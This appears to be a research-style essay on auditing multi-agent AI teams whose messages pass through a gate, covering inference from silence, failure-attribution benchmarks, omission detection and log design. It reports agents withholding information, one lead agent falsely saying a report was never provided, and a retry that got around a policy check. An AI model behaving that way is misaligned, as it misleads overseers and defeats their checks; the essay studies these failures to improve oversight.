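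The pump's gate has the same effect. Silence rules out a strong warning, which lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 4.4%. Someone who didn't know that A always reports strong warnings would have no reason to lower their estimate from 10%.

Silence can shift a receiver's best estimate and can reduce the uncertainty around it, and Soleymani and colleagues treat these two effects separately. B's estimate shifts because A reports only bad news. The optimal trigger for a linear plant is symmetric, so silence doesn't indicate whether the controller's estimate is too high or too low, and the estimate is the same as if the controller had ignored the silence. Silence still reduces the controller's uncertainty, because it rules out large errors in both directions.

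### A random walk with a limit

Suppose a quantity wanders at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, and its variance grows by 1 per unit of time. A sensor measures it continuously and sends a message whenever it has moved by 1 from the last reported value. Each message needs only one bit, for "up" or "down", because the receiver already has the size of the move. Between messages, the receiver keeps the last reported value as its estimate.

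The sensor sends one message per unit of time on average, and the receiver's mean squared error is 1/6. Sending the exact value once per unit on a fixed timetable would give a mean squared error of 1/2, because the error variance would grow from 0 to 1 between messages. *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) showed that sampling at limits outperforms a timetable for some simple systems. *Optimal Causal Rate-Constrained Sampling of the Wiener Process* (Guo and Kostina, 2019) proves that no other scheme does better for this random walk at an average of one bit per unit of time.

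The longer a gap lasts, the more it matters whether a reader of the log knows the rule. The table gives the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, that each kind of reader should assign to the estimate:

| Time since the last message | Gaps that last this long | Reader who doesn't know the rule | Reader who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.71 | 0.43 |
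| 1 | 37% | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 11% | 1.41 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 2.00 | 0.44 |

Both readers use the last reported value as their estimate. Without knowing the rule, a reader has to assume that the quantity drifts further from that value as the silence continues. A reader who knows the rule can tell that the quantity is still within 1 of the last report, so the uncertainty levels off however long the silence lasts.

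This depends on the limits being symmetric. If the sensor reported rises of 1 or more but only falls of 3 or more, a long silence would be evidence of a fall. The best estimate would move gradually towards the midpoint of the allowed range, which is 1 below the last reported value.

The calculation is harder for more complicated plants and rules because the receiver's uncertainty usually stops following a bell curve. Soleymani and colleagues describe several approximations that engineers have used instead, such as a sum of bell curves. An auditor working from the log of a trigger with an improvised rule would face the same problem.

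### What an auditor can rebuild

An auditor who has the model, the trigger's rule and every message with its exact time can rebuild the receiver's estimate at any moment, both for the random walk and for a controlled plant with recorded inputs. For the random walk, the auditor does this by adding up the ups and downs so far.

The sensor had the exact value throughout, but the auditor knows only that it was within 1 of the last report. The channel log can't show whether the sensor ever measured a deviation of 0.8.

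The bounds also apply only to what the rule measures. In the water tank, silence means the level mismatch is below 2, but it is not evidence about the bearing's temperature.

An auditor's inferences from silence may also differ from those the receiver made at the time. Trimpe's estimator ignores negative information (what the absence of a message implies) because this makes the estimator simpler to build. To reconstruct the estimate such a receiver acted on, an auditor has to ignore the silences too, then use them separately to work out what was happening.

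Some triggers make silence less informative, or even uninformative. Trimpe wants each sensor's use of the network to be known in advance, so that other devices can use the free slots. One design, the self-trigger, sets the time of the next message when it sends the current one. The sensor stays silent until then whatever happens, so its silence is no evidence about events in between. Another design, the predictive trigger, keeps monitoring the measurements but decides a fixed number of steps ahead. If that number is five, silence now reflects what the sensor had measured five steps ago. An auditor who mistook either design for an ordinary event trigger would draw false conclusions from the silence, even if the log was correct.

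Unlike the receiver, an auditor can read the next message as well as the last. If reports follow a fixed timetable and give exact values, drawing a straight line between successive reports cuts the mean squared error for the random walk from 1/2 to 1/6.

The threshold rule gains less from hindsight. Guessing the midpoint between successive values gives a mean squared error of 1/4, worse than the original 1/6, and is wrong by exactly 1/2 at the start and end of every gap. Guo and Kostina report that this guess halves the error to 1/12, which appears to be a mistake. A guess one sixth of the way towards the next value gives 5/36, or about 0.14, and a guess that also used the time within the gap would do better still. The threshold rule is three times as good as a timetable for the controller, but hindsight removes much of that advantage for someone who reads the log later.

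### Why exact times matter

The random walk's messages contain only "up" or "down", so their timing carries much of the information. If a log kept the messages in order but dropped their times, the auditor would know every value the sensor reported but not when each one applied. After 100 units of time, the sensor will have sent 100 messages, give or take 8, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the latest was the 92nd or the 108th.

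Guo and Kostina compare schemes that all use one bit per unit of time:

| Scheme | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule, with exact message times | 0.17 |
| Best compression of the whole walk, with unlimited delay but no timing information | 0.29 |
| One-bit messages on a fixed timetable | At least 0.83 |

The second scheme can wait until the walk is over before compressing it, but it still does worse than a sensor that uses the threshold rule and has to report immediately. The threshold rule does better because its message times depend on the walk, so the receiver learns from the times without needing any extra bits. The receiver learns nothing from message times on a fixed timetable because it knows them in advance.

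The auditor also needs to know which limit triggered each message, and this limit may vary. *Source Coding for a Wiener Process* (2025) avoids rounding error by sampling a random walk only when it hits a known threshold, but its thresholds follow a monotone function. An auditor would need that function to turn the recorded times back into values.

Timing matters even more when the plant is unstable. Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, study a plant whose mismatch grows exponentially between messages. The sensor sends a message when the mismatch reaches a limit, which shrinks over time in a way both sides know. If the message arrives instantly and both clocks are exact, the receiver can work out the size of the mismatch from the arrival time and needs only a single bit to learn its direction.

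The data-rate theorem sets a minimum on the information the controller needs, and with event triggers, part of that information comes from the timing of messages. The sensor can therefore send fewer bits than the minimum without violating the theorem.

An unknown delay on the link makes the timing information less useful. In one example from Khojasteh and colleagues, the mismatch doubles every 0.139 seconds if the controller does nothing. One bit per message is enough if delays never exceed about 0.086 seconds. If they can reach 0.139 seconds, the sensor has to send about 11.5 bits per second, as many as if the controller had no timing information. With longer delays it has to send even more.

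A known, fixed delay causes less trouble for an auditor than for a live receiver. For the random walk, Guo and Kostina show that a delay of δ adds δ to the receiver's mean squared error, so half a unit of delay raises it from 0.17 to 0.67. An auditor can subtract the delay from each arrival time and recover the original accuracy if the log is precise enough.

Coarse timestamps have much the same effect as an unknown delay, because the auditor can't tell exactly when the sensor sent the message. Khojasteh and colleagues derive the largest timing error at which the controller still meets their accuracy requirement. For the same plant with delays of up to 0.1 seconds, their formula gives a limit of about 0.034 seconds. A log that rounds to the nearest second can be wrong by half a second, and the auditor could then overestimate or underestimate the mismatch by a factor of up to 55.

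Few plants are this fast. If the mismatch grew and the limit shrank a thousand times more slowly, the same formula would allow an error of about a minute. The model also has no random disturbances, which would add more errors.

An auditor can't convert the time of a language-model agent's message into a value in this way, but still needs timestamps to establish the order of events. If the log shows only that the delivery agent read the note and the order agent closed the order, both at 10:42, the auditor can't tell whether a message could have arrived in time.

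### A third party who misses some packets

A log may also be missing packets that the controller received. Research on eavesdroppers shows how much this can worsen an outside observer's estimate of the plant's state. In *Remote State Estimation over Packet Dropping Links*, Leong, Quevedo and colleagues (2017) consider a sensor that reports over an unreliable link while an eavesdropper intercepts each packet with some probability. They prove that if the plant is unstable, some transmission policies keep the receiver's expected squared error bounded while the eavesdropper's grows without bound. Such policies exist for any interception probability below 1, including 0.99.

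A simpler case shows how a third party's average squared error can grow without bound. Suppose a plant's state doubles at each step and the sensor sends a packet every time, but the third party catches only a random half of them. Each further miss in a row is half as likely as the one before but roughly quadruples the squared error, so longer runs of misses add more and more to the average. If the third party caught four packets out of five, each further miss would be only a fifth as likely, and the average would stay bounded. The theorem is stronger because it covers every interception probability below 1.

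Even when its average error is unbounded, the eavesdropper can catch up with a single interception, because each packet in this model contains the sensor's full estimate. Leong and colleagues also measure the information that reaches the eavesdropper, and prove that for an unstable plant the expected amount can't be reduced to zero while the receiver's error stays bounded.

Lu, Leong and Quevedo (2019) point out in *An event-triggered transmission scheduling strategy for remote state estimation* that the error can grow without bound only if the plant is unstable. In a stable plant, old disturbances fade, so the error stays bounded even for someone who never receives a packet. They add that stable systems are common because most unstable plants have a controller to regulate them in practice.

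An auditor with a complete channel log has every packet the receiver had and can do at least as well, given the same model and inputs. The theorem's result for the eavesdropper doesn't apply to this auditor, because a complete log corresponds to an interception probability of exactly 1, which the theorem excludes. In these models, the decision to send doesn't depend on the plant's state, so the receiver and the eavesdropper can learn nothing about the state from silence. The theorem therefore has no bearing on withheld messages or the signalling effect.

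The results are more relevant to an operator who saves space by keeping only a sample of the messages. Even then, an auditor who reads the log afterwards is better off than an eavesdropper listening live. With the control inputs and one later packet, the auditor can work backwards through a gap. If the plant doubles its state at each step, each step back halves any error instead of doubling it. The auditor can't do this for the stretch after the last surviving packet, which may be the stretch they most need to see if the log stops because the plant broke down. A live monitor with a sampled feed always has this problem when estimating the current state, because no later packet has arrived yet.

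### Six explanations for a silent Minecraft agent

In the control examples, silence has one meaning because there is one rule and a perfect link. The gate that Jian and colleagues built for Minecraft has several stages, and an agent can go silent at any of them. Of the problems that agents resolved in the custom MindCraft tests, they handled 76.5% without involving a teammate, so silence was the normal outcome.

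| Why the agent sent nothing | What an auditor who knew the reason could infer |
|---|---|
| The software detected no problem | The agent had none of the construction problems on the software's list, as far as the software could tell |
| A fixed rule kept the problem local | The agent probably had an obvious way to fix it |
| The score was too low | The score was 4 or less |
| The model judge chose to stay local | The score was 5, 6 or 7, and the model preferred a local solution |
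| A cooldown was in force | A recent request about the same type of problem had failed |
| Something broke | Little or nothing about the agent's situation |

The channel log looks the same in all six cases, but an auditor who knows the reason for the silence can sometimes infer a good deal. For example, the gate escalates anything that scores 8 or more, so a low score rules out a problem that blocks all other work and stops every agent. Such a problem has the maximum values for criticality and downstream impact, so it scores at least 4×3 + 2×3 − 2×3 − 1×3 = 9, even if the agent could fix it easily and a teammate had just refused to help.

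Silence during a cooldown doesn't show that nothing serious is wrong. The whole team may be waiting for a part, but the agent will still stay silent because a teammate has just replied that it can't supply one. An auditor who mistakenly attributed this silence to a low score would miss the problem.

The published description leaves some of these cases unclear. Jian and colleagues give examples of the fixed rules but not the full set. Their text describes a mandatory cooldown after a failed request, but their pseudocode only increases the history penalty and has no separate step that blocks a new request. They explain what happens when a request times out or a teammate refuses it, but they don't discuss crashed agents or lost messages. An auditor would need the code that was running to resolve these cases.

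The auditor would also need to know when anyone changed the rule. Jian and colleagues tested a wider range for the judge, which works out at scores of 1 to 10 instead of 5 to 7. Task success was 33.1% with the wide range and 32.8% with the narrow one. The wide range increased the share of problems the judge handled from 18.5% to 47.2% and tripled token use. An operator could reasonably switch from one range to the other, and the auditor could hardly tell from the quality of the buildings.

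But switching to the wide range weakens what an auditor can infer from silence. A problem that stops the whole team can now score 9 and go to the judge, which may keep it local. Silence therefore no longer rules out such a problem, even when the auditor knows that no cooldown was in force and nothing had broken. If the operator didn't record the date of the switch, the auditor can't tell which silences do rule one out.

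Sometimes an auditor can detect a change in the gate's rule from the messages themselves. Suppose the pump's gate used to send both weak and strong warnings, then stopped sending the weak ones. Weak warnings occur on one shift in five, so the probability of seeing none by chance would fall below 5% after 14 shifts. For any single silence during those shifts, the auditor couldn't tell whether A had a normal reading or a weak warning that the new rule withheld. The Minecraft gate would be harder to check this way because its problems vary much more than three sensor readings do.

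The judge makes silence harder to interpret even if the rules never change. To draw a conclusion from silence, an auditor has to know how likely it was in each situation that might have occurred. A threshold gives a definite answer, but there is no ready formula for when a language model will answer "stay local". Changing the judge's model barely affected average task success, but the models may have decided individual cases differently, so an auditor would need to know which one was in use. With the original model and the decision card, the auditor could run the judge many times and count how often it stays silent. Without the judge's recorded answer, this gives only a probability for what happened at the time. If the operator kept neither the card nor the model's name, the auditor can't even estimate that probability.

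Faults weaken every inference from silence, including those from a simple threshold. Suppose the link to the pump's controller loses 5% of A's messages. In 1,000 shifts, B would miss 5 of the 100 strong warnings and run the pump, and 3 of those shifts would end in a breakdown. Breakdowns after silence would rise from 40 to 43. An auditor who relied on the rule and assumed a perfect link would rule out a strong warning in all 43 cases and be wrong in 3 of them.

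## What tests show about auditing from partial and long records

The pump and the Minecraft gate show how evidence can go missing, but not how often missing evidence would lead an auditor to a wrong answer. The closest measurements come from research on failure attribution, the task of identifying which agent and which step caused a team's failure. Researchers give an auditor, usually a language model, the record of a failed run and compare its answer with human annotators' label.

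### Taking away what the agents read

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a set of annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The methods they tested identified the agent responsible for a failure with at most 53.5% accuracy and the step responsible with at most 14.2%, and some did worse than random guessing.

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote, but not the prompts and context they were responding to. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, went through its 184 cases and found that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. They then built TraceElephant, a benchmark with fuller records. They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed:

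| System | How it works | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | A controller assembles a new team for each task | 85 |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | A single agent, with separate parts for planning and using tools, edits code | 44 |

Software placed between each system and its language model copied every request and reply. The record of a step therefore includes everything the agent received as well as what it produced. Each run's metadata contains the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

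Three people with at least a year's experience of debugging such systems labelled the failures. They looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invented a fact and another agent responsible for checking facts missed it, they blamed the checker, because the team could still have recovered until then. The annotators settled uncertain cases by discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs evenly among the three, so it is unclear how many runs had more than one independent reader before the discussion.

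The auditor in the main test was GPT-4o. It could list all the outputs, open the input and output of any step, and submit an answer when ready. It also knew the correct answer to the task or, for code, the test results. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record:

| Record | Agent identified | Step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
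| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports that the full trace improves accuracy by 22% for the agent and 76% for the step. These are relative gains over the poorest record, and they make the step look far more sensitive to missing information. In percentage points, the gains are almost the same, at 12 for the agent and 13 for the step. Out of 220 failures, the auditor identified about 26 more agents and 29 more steps with the full trace.

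In this test, the agents had received the information, and the researchers hid the record of it from the auditor. A gate instead stops an agent from receiving the information, so in the connector example, even a complete log of the order agent's input would not show that the delivery agent had read "type B".

The result is therefore most directly relevant to what the receiving agent knew. Chen and colleagues removed every agent's inputs together. To test how well an auditor can establish what a silent agent knew, researchers would have to remove the sender's inputs and keep the receiver's.

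An auditor using their labels also cannot blame a gate for withholding a message unless the software logs that decision as an action. Each label has to name a step, exactly one component acts at each step, and an unlogged decision has no step number. In the connector case, the auditor would have to blame the order agent for closing the order, or the delivery agent for its last action.

Even the auditor with the poorest record in these tests had every agent's outputs, including tool calls. An operator who keeps only the channel log of a gated team could be worse off than that auditor.

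### When the label is in doubt

Even with the full trace, the auditor got the step wrong in 70% of cases, partly because GPT-4o was already an old model when the benchmark appeared. A current model may do much better. But the auditor knew the right answer, which raised its accuracy. Without the answer, its accuracy fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step.

Some mistakes are hard to find because they take a long time to show. A bad plan, for example, can look reasonable until several agents have tried to carry it out. In Magentic-One, the auditor identified 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first third, where most of that system's failures began.

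Letting the auditor rerun the system raised its accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30% to 33%. The auditor proposed up to three suspect steps, changed the input at each one, and checked whether the problem went away over the next three steps.

The labels may be wrong too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. In nine of the 14, the team had made several attempts with different strategies, each with its own mistake. In five, the fault lay between two agents. One orchestrator, for example, told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

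| Auditor | Step accuracy, 15 clear cases | Step accuracy, 14 uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

The newer model did better on cases with sound labels and worse on cases with doubtful ones. With so few cases, this could be chance, but the same pattern would be expected if some of the labels were wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that one failure can have several valid attributions.

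More logging won't settle a question that has no single answer, but most of the four audit questions do have one. For example, whether the delivery agent had read the note is a matter of fact, even if people disagree about whose fault the complaint was.

### Can a transcript show an omission?

The usual vocabulary for failures in agent teams comes from MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the MAST dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks. One mode is information withholding, in which an agent fails to share something another agent needs.

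A reader can't apply that label without knowing what information the agent had. *EDGE* (2026) includes instructions for a model that repairs failed runs. Before rewriting a step, the model must identify the withheld information and explain why the receiver needed it, and it must not invent anything that wasn't available. A model given only the channel log from the connector case couldn't follow these instructions, because "type B" doesn't appear in that log.

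Some labelling methods still work from conversation logs. *ASCon* (2026) gives its judge the example of an agent that knows a software library has a bug but doesn't mention it. The judge can catch this if the bug appears elsewhere in the log, such as in a tool's output or something the agent wrote earlier. Otherwise, the agent appears not to have known about it.

Published rates for this kind of omission differ widely. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives 0.8%, while *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives 18.5%. The smaller figure appears to be a share of all failures, and the larger is a share of conversations, each of which can have several failures. 18.5% of conversations is equivalent to about 5.6% of failures, which is still seven times the other rate. The tasks also differ, so neither figure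 measures how common omission is in general. *Maat* (2026) leaves such frequencies out because they have changed between revisions of MAST.

The second study is more useful for what it reveals about the label. Its authors trained small language models to share information, and tested them on HiddenBench, where each agent starts with private facts that the team needs for a joint decision. Since the researchers knew every private fact, they could count how many the agents stated:

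| Model | Private facts stated before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.9% | 15.3% |

A separate judge, GPT-5 mini, labelled the conversations with MAST's categories. It marked 18.5% of them for information withholding before training and 18.7% afterwards, even though all three models had become more forthcoming. The labels also didn't reflect how much the agents left out before training, which for Gemma was about nine in ten private facts.

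This evidence is only suggestive. The judge's rate also covers two other tasks, one of which is a maths exercise with no obvious private facts to withhold. Some of the unstated facts may not have mattered. The count of stated facts is also rough, since it relies on matching 60% of a fact's content words and could miss a paraphrase. A proper check would compare the judge's label with the known omissions in each conversation.

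Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, each in its own sealed environment with its own files. They could check omissions directly because they had the logs of each environment. In one legal task, the lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. The logs showed that another agent held the report and that the lead had never contacted that agent. The researchers write that an outside observer without those logs can't distinguish a false "not provided" from deliberate deception.

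Incomplete logs can also make an honest agent look dishonest. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that gaps in an environment's log could cause their checks to flag a statement as fabricated even when the agent's work was correct. An operator therefore has a reason to keep local logs even if it expects every agent to behave well.

Their agents often had competing interests, unlike a team that shares one loss, and left messages unsent by choice, not because of a gate. But the same problem of evidence arises in both settings. The researchers also found that a lead agent's failure to consult its peers may not affect the final score, which mostly reflects what the lead can produce from its own files. An audit that examines only failed runs, as TraceElephant does, would miss this failure when the run still succeeds.

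A reader can sometimes detect an omission without access to private state if someone has specified in advance what a message must contain. *Maat* proposes checking each handoff for required fields. This would catch a delivery report with no connector type, but it would miss the omission of a fact that nobody had thought to require, and it cannot be applied when there is no handoff.

### The trouble with complete records

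Reid and colleagues call it "oversight illegibility" when a reviewer can't easily work out what a team of agents did as a whole, even though each agent's actions may be logged and readable. If a gate cuts a team's messages from 78 to 11, as one did in Minecraft, the reviewer has far fewer handoffs to piece together.

Reid and colleagues argue for this from how people review logs, but they give no figure for how much accuracy a reviewer loses. The attribution experiments provide some indirect measurements, at least for language-model reviewers. Ma and colleagues added step numbers to one set of Who&When logs and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidance to the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the step responsible for the failure rose from 6% to 24%, although the logs contained no new evidence about the failure.

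TraceElephant has a similar result. With the same full traces, GPT-4o identified 28% of the decisive steps when it read the whole trace at once, 17% when it read one step at a time, and 13% when it repeatedly chose which half of the trace to search. Reading one step at a time lowered accuracy about as much as removing all the inputs and metadata, which reduced the whole-trace result from 28% to 16%.

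But these results don't show that a shorter record would have been better. Whenever Chen, Wang and colleagues added inputs or metadata without changing the method of reading, accuracy rose, even though the trace got longer. GPT-4o did best when it could see an overview and open individual steps as needed.

Kim and colleagues, who argue that visibility is not the same as auditability, built LEDGER on a similar idea. It reorganises the record of an agent's session in three layers:

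1. Trace records preserve the messages, tool calls and results in their original order. Ordinary code extracts them from the transcript.
2. Evidence nodes group closely related records, such as a command and its output, or represent a file or a plot. A language model decides how to group them.
3. Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data or checking a result. The model decides this too.

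The model also adds labelled links that show, for example, that a command produced a file, that a test checked it, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can follow these links from the agent's conclusion back to the original records.

Kim and colleagues tried this on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In one, the agent added a function to a software library. Its final report mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed that the agent had tested the main function, then noticed a problem with missing nodes, fixed it, and written another test for the fix. The reviewer could see which test supported which part of the result.

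The tests of LEDGER didn't measure whether reviewers answered more accurately with it than without it, and both sessions had a single agent. The model may group records wrongly or add a false link, so LEDGER keeps the original records available.

LEDGER makes a long record easier to use without deleting any of it, so it gives operators little reason to expect the same benefit from a gate. It would also have trouble helping a reviewer find withheld messages. A reviewer who starts from the order agent's conclusion can follow links only to the work that contributed to it. The note about type B didn't contribute, so no path leads to it, even if the delivery agent's transcript is in the graph. The reviewer would have to ask separately what else the team had known.

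### A trader, a risk manager and four claims

An experiment in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives some support to the idea that a little well-chosen communication can serve both a team and its overseer. Two GPT-4.1 agents play a Trader, who proposes a financial position, and a Risk Manager, who approves or rejects it. Only the Trader knows its true risk figures and whether it means to hedge or speculate. In about half the episodes, the proposal complies with the limits but comes within 8% of them, so the Risk Manager can't tell from the proposal alone whether it is safe.

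In one condition the Trader sends only its proposal. In the other it adds an explanation averaging 17 to 18 words and four claims in fixed fields about its intent, total risk, exposure to price movements and confidence. The Risk Manager audits some proposals at random, comparing the claims with the truth. Each setting had 200 episodes, repeated five times.

| Chance of an audit | Borderline approvals, no claims | Borderline approvals, with claims | Joint payoff, no claims | Joint payoff, with claims |
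|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 9% | Over 96% | 0.24 | 1.64 |
| 100% | 0% | Over 96% | −0.07 | 1.54 |

All the borderline proposals were compliant, so each rejection was a missed opportunity. Adding the claims didn't lead the Risk Manager to approve bad proposals. At most 1.2% of the approved proposals broke the limits in any setting.

Approvals collapse without claims largely because of the Risk Manager's rules. The Risk Manager has to reject a borderline proposal that comes without claims, unless its figures are comfortably within the limits, and it also has to reject one if an audit is inconclusive. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model would become this cautious without such rules.

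Bańka and Chudziak attribute the benefit to claims that the Risk Manager can check. But approvals were just as high when the Risk Manager never checked any, and no condition had the Trader explain itself in ordinary prose. The advantage could therefore come from the extra information rather than its structure.

The finding that a spot check of one claim works as well as checking all four is also doubtful. Full audits found a problem 26% of the time. If those problems lay in individual claims, checking one claim at random should have found a problem at least a quarter as often, or about 6.5% of the time, but the spot checks found none. The rate of bad approvals stayed low anyway, so the audits may have had little to do with keeping it low.

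Even so, the example matters for gating because the same few words help both the receiver and a later auditor. A gate calibrated on the joint payoff would learn to send the Trader's claims, since they are short and approvals depend on them. The channel log would then show what the Trader claimed about its intent and risk, but the auditor would still need the Trader's own figures to check whether the claims were true. The experiment supplied these figures automatically. In a real company, they would have to come from a local log.

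The claims also cover only what the designers thought to ask for. If the Trader had detected that its price data were an hour old, it could not have reported this in any of the four fields.

On present evidence, missing records hinder an auditor more than long ones do. An operator can add an index, a summary or a better search tool to a long record at any time, even after an incident, but none of these can recover information that no log contains. This is a reason to keep local logs, but it isn't a reason to avoid gates.

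### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies a gate's strictness. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of agent teams, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, that how agents collaborate affects which failures anyone can observe and attribute, and that earlier surveys have largely neglected this connection.

A direct test needs tasks in which the researchers know what information each agent had. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) introduces such tasks. In one, three simulated robots must decide whether to serve a sandwich. One robot has a note saying that fruit with black dots is spoiled, and only another robot's camera shows the tomato. In a failed run, the first robot never mentions the note and the team serves the sandwich.

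In these tasks, going ahead is right in half the cases, so a team that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The researchers also record whether the team found and correctly used all the evidence it needed, which separates sound decisions from lucky ones. When they gave every robot all the images and notes in the living-room task, teams running GPT-5.6 Luna were right every time. Mistakes in the ordinary version of that task therefore come from the way information is divided. The strongest models they tested, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, solve the household tasks but still struggle with a larger hospital task, where robots search six rooms before a patient's scan. The hospital task would therefore produce enough failures to study even with today's best teams.

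The experiment would run the same tasks with the same models at four gate thresholds, from fully open to nearly closed, and repeat each run because language models can behave differently each time. For every run, the researchers would prepare two records, one with only the channel log and one that adds all the local logs. Different auditors would receive each version and answer the four audit questions without seeing the researchers' answer key.

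| Audit question | How to score the answer |
|---|---|
| What did the team do? | Compare it with the simulator's record of actions |
| What did the receiving agent know when it acted? | Compare the auditor's list of facts with the agent's saved context |
| What did the silent agent know when it stayed silent? | For a sample of silences, compare the answer with the evidence the agent had by then |
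| Did the gate follow its rule, and was that rule acceptable? | Break the rule on purpose in some runs and see whether the auditor notices; compare views on acceptability with those of experts who have seen everything |

Auditors should give probabilities, or at least be able to answer "cannot tell". A plain accuracy score would reward the auditor in the pump example who answers "yes" after every silent breakdown.

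The auditors should include people as well as language models, since the worry is mainly that people won't be able to understand the records. Reid and colleagues suggest a suitable test, in which human reviewers reconstruct a completed piece of work and say what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation then measures their accuracy, speed and confidence, and records which handoffs they missed. Speed matters because a reviewer might need a day to get the right answer from the full logs.

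A stricter gate also changes what the team does. A team that shares less may fail more often, or in ways that are easier to spot, and audit accuracy could change for that reason alone. To separate the two effects, the researchers could leave the channel open, have the gate only mark the messages it would have stopped, and delete those messages from the auditor's copy. The team would behave the same way at every threshold, and only the record would differ. However, agents would sometimes act on messages that the auditor can't see, which never happens with a real gate, so the experiment needs both this version and the one with a real gate.

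The main question is whether local logs change the effect of the threshold. If auditors do worse under a strict gate when they have only the channel log, but equally well under every gate when they also have the local logs, gating is harmless to an audit as long as those logs are kept. If they do worse under a strict gate even with the local logs, they must have been relying on messages to navigate the rest of the record. If they do better under a strict gate, the people who expect gating to produce a clearer record are right.

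The experiment would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one in TraceElephant (66% versus 54%) at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 260 audited runs in each condition. Four thresholds and two kinds of record make eight conditions, or about 2,100 audits. Language models could do these cheaply, and human reviewers could audit a smaller sample, mostly from the most lenient and the strictest gate.

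## Recording decisions that were never sent as messages

An operator can withhold messages and still keep an audit record, as long as someone decides in advance what the software should log. Olegård and Axelsson (2024), in *When is logging sufficient?*, observe that researchers have mostly filtered existing security logs instead of working out what a log should contain. Filtering can't recover a withheld message that was never logged.

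### What an auditor's verdict needs

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to the evidence it requires. A verdict has five parts: an action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part gives one dimension of auditability:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures |
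|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility |
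| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | A scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digital signatures) |

A system can do well on four of these and fail the fifth. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks the first version of an agent's email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether it passed on the first try or was a retry that got around the policy.

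For the first measure, Nian and colleagues count tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations as relevant actions, but not staying silent. A gated team could therefore score 100% for recording its actions while keeping no record of the messages it withheld. To apply the framework to a gate, an operator has to add each gating decision to the list of relevant actions.

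Nian and colleagues show that one missing field can make a policy check undecidable, so such a record must contain every field the check needs. Suppose the pump's policy is that A may stay silent only when the benefits of sending a message don't outweigh the drawbacks. If the record held scores but no threshold, an auditor couldn't tell whether any of the 900 silences followed the policy. Storing one copy of the gate's rule would fix this, provided the entries show which version of the rule applied. Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it means that operators have to choose the fields before the first run.

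### An entry for one weak warning

A gate log needs an entry every time the gate runs, whether it sends the message or withholds it. For a weak warning on shift 412, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 412; 3 December 2026, 06:00:04 |
| Private state | Sensor record 412 in A's local log, with its hash |
| Features | Weak warning; 15% chance of a fault; B runs the pump if it hears nothing |
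| Score | 15 − 15 = 0 |
| Threshold | 2, the cost of a message |
| Rule version | Pump gate, version 3 |
| Judge's input and output | None, because the rule settled the case |
| Outcome | Withheld: score below threshold |

The score is B's expected loss without the message minus its expected loss with it. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so the entry can use the hash to identify the sensor record without containing a copy.

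If the pump breaks down on shift 412, an auditor can see from this entry that A had a weak warning and that the gate followed version 3 of its rule, which allowed a 15% chance of a fault.

The outcome field should also name the stage that made the decision, so that a silence during one of the Minecraft gate's cooldowns doesn't look like a broken rule.

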